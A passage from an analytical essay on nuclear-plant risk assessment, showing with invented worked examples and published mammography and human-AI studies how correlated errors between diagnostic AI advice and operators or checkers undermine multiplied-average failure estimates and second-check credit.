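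0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.0061

which is 6.6 times as high. The covariance supplies the missing 0.0052.

The average of 0.0775 is misleading because it mostly describes routine situations, whereas most of the wrong advice comes in unusual ones. When the advice is wrong, these crews follow it 0.0061 ÷ 0.0119 = 51 per cent of the time, and an analyst could safely multiply 0.0119 by that figure. An experimenter who inserts wrong advice at random into ordinary faults will instead measure a rate close to 0.0775. Measuring the right rate requires situations in which the actual model goes wrong.

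In a PRA, suppose the initiating event occurs once in 100 years and a crew that has followed wrong advice fails to recover 30 per cent of the time. The yearly frequency of failure is

0.01 × 0.0061 × 0.3 = 0.000018

or about once in 55,000 years, and 98 per cent of it comes from the unusual situations. Multiplying the averages would have given once in 360,000 years.

The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are also invented, although the range for following wrong advice in unusual situations, 0.1 to 0.7, roughly matches the measured shares of doctors and pilots who were misled.

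| Input | Value used | Range tried | Failures per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong, unusual situations | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.9 | 2.1 to 81 |
| Share of unusual situations | 5% | 0.5% to 10% | 2.1 to 36 |
| Crew fails to recover | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 | 6.1 to 61 |
| Crew follows wrong advice, unusual situations | 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 3.3 to 21 |
| Advice wrong, routine situations | 0.002 | 0.0002 to 0.02 | 18 to 21 |
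| Crew follows wrong advice, routine situations | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 18 to 21 |

The result depends most on how often the model is wrong in unusual situations, which is also one of the hardest inputs to measure. The routine figures have little effect on it. Eliminating every routine error would reduce the model's total errors by 16 per cent but the risk by less than 2 per cent.

The chance of recovery may also vary with the situation. Suppose crews fail to recover 27 per cent of the time in routine situations and 87 per cent in unusual ones. The average over all situations is still 30 per cent, but the frequency almost triples, to 52 failures per million years. The analyst therefore has to multiply all three probabilities within each kind of situation before averaging.

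Two kinds of situation may be too few. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, warn that a class of cases can mix easy ones, where person and machine both succeed, with hard ones, where both fail. In a PRA, "small leak" could be such a class, and an analyst who used one m and one h for all small leaks would then have the same problem with averages on a smaller scale.

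### Cancers that readers and software both missed

The most detailed evidence comes from breast screening, where Strigini and colleagues applied the same theory to specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts. The software marked areas of the X-ray film for the reader to examine, and the reader decided whether to recall the patient for tests. The manufacturer meant the prompts only to draw attention to suspicious areas, and an unmarked film was not supposed to mean that the patient was healthy.

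Strigini and colleagues first worked through a hypothetical case with realistic error rates. Readers missed 18 per cent of easy cancers when the software failed and 14 per cent when it succeeded. For difficult cancers, the figures were 90 and 40 per cent. If one cancer in ten was difficult, readers missed 18.9 per cent overall. Making the software ten times better at easy cancers reduced this only to 18.7 per cent, but the same improvement on difficult cancers reduced it to 17.1 per cent, because those were the cancers for which readers depended on the prompts.

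Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, then collected data on what readers did when the software failed. They chose 60 sets of films, 30 of which showed cancer. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 11 and marked nothing in nine. Twenty readers saw the films with the prompts, and 19 others saw them without.

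| Cancers | Found with prompts | Found without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| All | 52% | 68% |

The last column shows that the cancers the software missed were also harder for people to find. Readers who never saw its output found only 46 per cent of the cancers it had left unmarked, compared with 90 per cent of those it had marked correctly. The prompts seem to have made matters worse, since readers who used them found fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers who did not. Alberdi and colleagues think that some readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance and either searched less carefully or dismissed something they had already noticed.

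Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers without prompts also found more of the correctly marked cancers and recalled more healthy patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, but that group may have been readier to recall people. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Even with those excluded, readers found 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with prompts and 54 per cent without prompts. The gap between the groups was also much larger for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones, which a general readiness to recall patients would not easily explain.

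In a larger British trial, the same 50 readers saw 180 sets of films both with and without prompts, which avoided the problem of different groups. The trial found no significant average effect. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the trial's 60 cancers, dividing them by the share of readers who had missed them without prompts. The software correctly marked 82 per cent of the 45 easier cancers, and the 44 less skilled readers found 90 per cent of them without prompts. For the 15 harder cancers, these figures fell to 27 and 29 per cent.

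These rates allow an estimate of the covariance. If the software and the 44 readers had missed cancers independently, about 8 per cent of cancers would have been missed by both. Using the separate rates for easier and harder cancers gives 14 per cent. The estimate is rough, partly because the paper gives 41 correctly marked cancers in one table and 45 in another.

Although prompts had no effect on average, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with them, while the six most skilled found 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones. But Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and six readers is a small group. They had also picked out the six by their scores without prompts, so some of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good session. They considered this unlikely because a reader's skill score had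 no statistically significant correlation with the share of cancers the reader found, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak evidence.

### Newer evidence

Recent experiments with language models show the same two effects. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 questions on facts, reasoning and the behaviour of AI systems to AI models and to people in groups of three. One model was wrong on 34.7 per cent of the questions and the groups on 37.5 per cent. The model and the groups were both wrong on 22 per cent of the questions, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

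Shi and colleagues also gave people three possible answers from the same model, with reasons, in random order. The groups' overall accuracy barely fell, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. But on questions that the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, so the people and the model were now both wrong on about 28 per cent of all questions. A plant that measured only overall accuracy could miss such a change. The comparison was not controlled, and the answers the model gave when tested separately did not always match the advice people saw.

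People also seem to follow wrong advice readily when a question is hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference, but not well.

In medicine, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a mammogram study, *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for newer AI. It also cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors were more similar to each other than to doctors' errors. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models and 0.41 between those of people and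 models, which still leaves a lot of shared failure.

None of these participants was a nuclear operator, so the studies can't be used to estimate the covariance for a control room. But they all suggest that it is positive. At Halden, a double break delayed half the crews, and a model trained on single faults would probably fail on it too. An analyst without better data should assume a positive covariance.

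### How much credit a second check deserves

PRAs often give credit for a colleague, a procedure or an emergency team that could catch an error. That credit is much too high if the checker has seen the same wrong advice or finds the same accidents difficult.

Suppose a supervisor in the invented example misses the crew's error 10 per cent of the time in routine situations and 70 per cent in unusual ones. Almost all the errors that reach the supervisor come from unusual situations, so the supervisor misses 69 per cent of them and reduces the risk by less than a third. Using the average miss rate over all situations, 13 per cent, would wrongly suggest a nearly eightfold reduction. At Oconee, too, cues that looked like separate chances to notice the leak were all explained in the same mistaken way.

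Existing guidance on dependence does not quite cover shared advice. NRC (2025) defines dependency as the effect of one failed human action on later ones. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) is the detailed guidance that accompanies IDHEAS-ECA. According to an NRC presentation, analysts use it to check whether two failures share a function or system, a procedure, a location or personnel, and how close together they occur. Wrong advice can cause two people to err at the same moment, without either error causing the other. An analyst could treat the software as a shared system, but would have to think of doing so.

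A newer method from the Electric Power Research Institute looks for a single cause that could defeat several actions and adds it to the fault tree as one event. This structure suits wrong advice well. However, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts consider misleading information only if the actions depend on a common set of instruments. They drop it if those instruments are sufficiently redundant and diverse. A plant could have dozens of diverse gauges and one program that interprets them all, so the analyst should count the program's diagnosis as a shared instrument.

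When no specific cause remains, the method still includes a probability that the crew pursues the wrong goal. The recommended value is 0.0005 if the crew has less than an hour to recover, and 0.00005 if it has longer, because an emergency team or extra staff may then arrive. In the invented example, the chance of following wrong advice and not recovering is 0.0018 per accident, nearly four times 0.0005. Thornsbury and colleagues apply 0.0005 to protecting the seals of the main coolant pumps, a task at which all four crews failed in the American simulator study. That result suggests that the probability differs greatly between situations, but it does not refute 0.0005 as an average, because the scenario was deliberately hard.

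Analysts would also need to reconsider the tenfold credit for outside help. At Three Mile Island and Crystal River, outsiders brought a different view of the event, but an emergency team that saw the same diagnosis in the same software as the crew might not.

A second opinion is most useful if the person forms it before seeing the advice. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a language model gave all of a clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered after the clinician, but only 3 per cent when it answered first. People can be swayed in the same way, and telling them to think for themselves may not be enough. The mammogram readers were told to examine the films before looking at the prompts. A plant could enforce the order by hiding the software's diagnosis until an operator had entered their own, though a fast accident might not leave time for this.

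Another program would probably be a less independent checker than a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues this for software that AI models write and test, using the same covariance formula. It concedes that people who learn from the same textbooks make similar mistakes, but argues that people and models learn from different data and towards different goals. The lower correlation that Shi and colleagues measured between people and models supports this. Models may also agree with each other most where people struggle. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that models' results on skin images were more alike for images that two dermatologists had both got wrong. Some of that agreement was on correct answers, and the sample was small.

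A procedure deserves credit if it makes the crew check something that would contradict the wrong diagnosis. In the double break, a radiation check would deserve none, because the readings are normal and seem to confirm a simple steam line break. Comparing the water levels in the steam generators might deserve substantial credit, since a rising level would reveal the damaged one. If the crew chose the procedure because of the advice, the analyst should check whether that procedure contains such a step.

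Experiments are unlikely to prove that crew and software fail independently. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit in which a hospital compares the errors of its doctors and a model on the same cases. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. The Halden study, by comparison, had 14 crews. To give full credit for an independent check, an analyst therefore needs to argue from how the check works, for example that it relies on a gauge the software does not use.

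### Errors prevented and errors caused

A PRA that counted only wrong advice would make every support system look harmful. Povyakalo and colleagues calculate the change in the share of correct decisions as the share that the computer corrected minus the share that it changed from right to wrong.

As before, e₀ and e₁ are the error rates without advice and with wrong advice. Let e₂ be the rate with correct advice. If m is the chance that the advice is wrong, the system prevents more errors than it causes when

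(1 − m) × (e₀ − e₂) > m × (e₁ − e₀)

The two sides are equal when

m = (e₀ − e₂) ÷ (e₁ − e₂)

This calculation produced the estimate that biased AI advice to clinicians would break even at 20 to 28 per cent. The next table applies the calculation to the invented example, with new figures for the crew's errors without advice and with correct advice. The example is simplified so that a crew given wrong advice errs only by following it.

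| Situation | No advice (e₀) | Correct advice (e₂) | Wrong advice (e₁) | Break-even m | Actual m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Unusual | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The system helps in both kinds of situation, even though it is wrong in a fifth of the unusual ones. With the same initiating event and chance of recovery as before, it lowers the frequency of failure from 74 to 45 per million years, and wrong advice accounts for 18 of the 45. Multiplying the average rates would overstate the benefit by about half.

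If the model were wrong in 90 per cent of unusual situations, the frequency would rise to 97 per million years, and the plant would be safer without the system. The overall break-even point for unusual situations is about 0.59 if routine errors are just as harmful, because having fewer routine errors offsets some of the harm in unusual situations. It falls to 0.4 if routine errors never lead to damage. PRA analysts should therefore weight errors by their consequences.

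There are good reasons to expect some benefit from machine advice. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. It argues that even a mediocre system can help a great deal if its errors are largely independent of the user's. In its example, a researcher finds 80 per cent of hazards and an assistant finds 70 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only 6 per cent of the hazards, but if the assistant missed everything the researcher missed, they would both miss 20 per cent and the assistant would add nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that an aid's value depends on how much new information it gives people and whether they use it well. A diagnostic model that reads the same gauges as the crew can add value only by interpreting the readings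 faster or better.

People may not achieve the gain available from combining their answers with a model's. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, accuracy would have risen from 65 per cent for the model alone to 78 per cent if the right answer had been chosen whenever either the model or the unaided group had it. The researchers tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best rule for choosing between person and model in each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone.

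A plant could keep more of the benefit by switching the advice off in situations where tests put m above its break-even value. The software would have to recognise those situations from conditions such as pressure, power level or equipment out of service. It could not use the type of accident, because that is what it is meant to diagnose.
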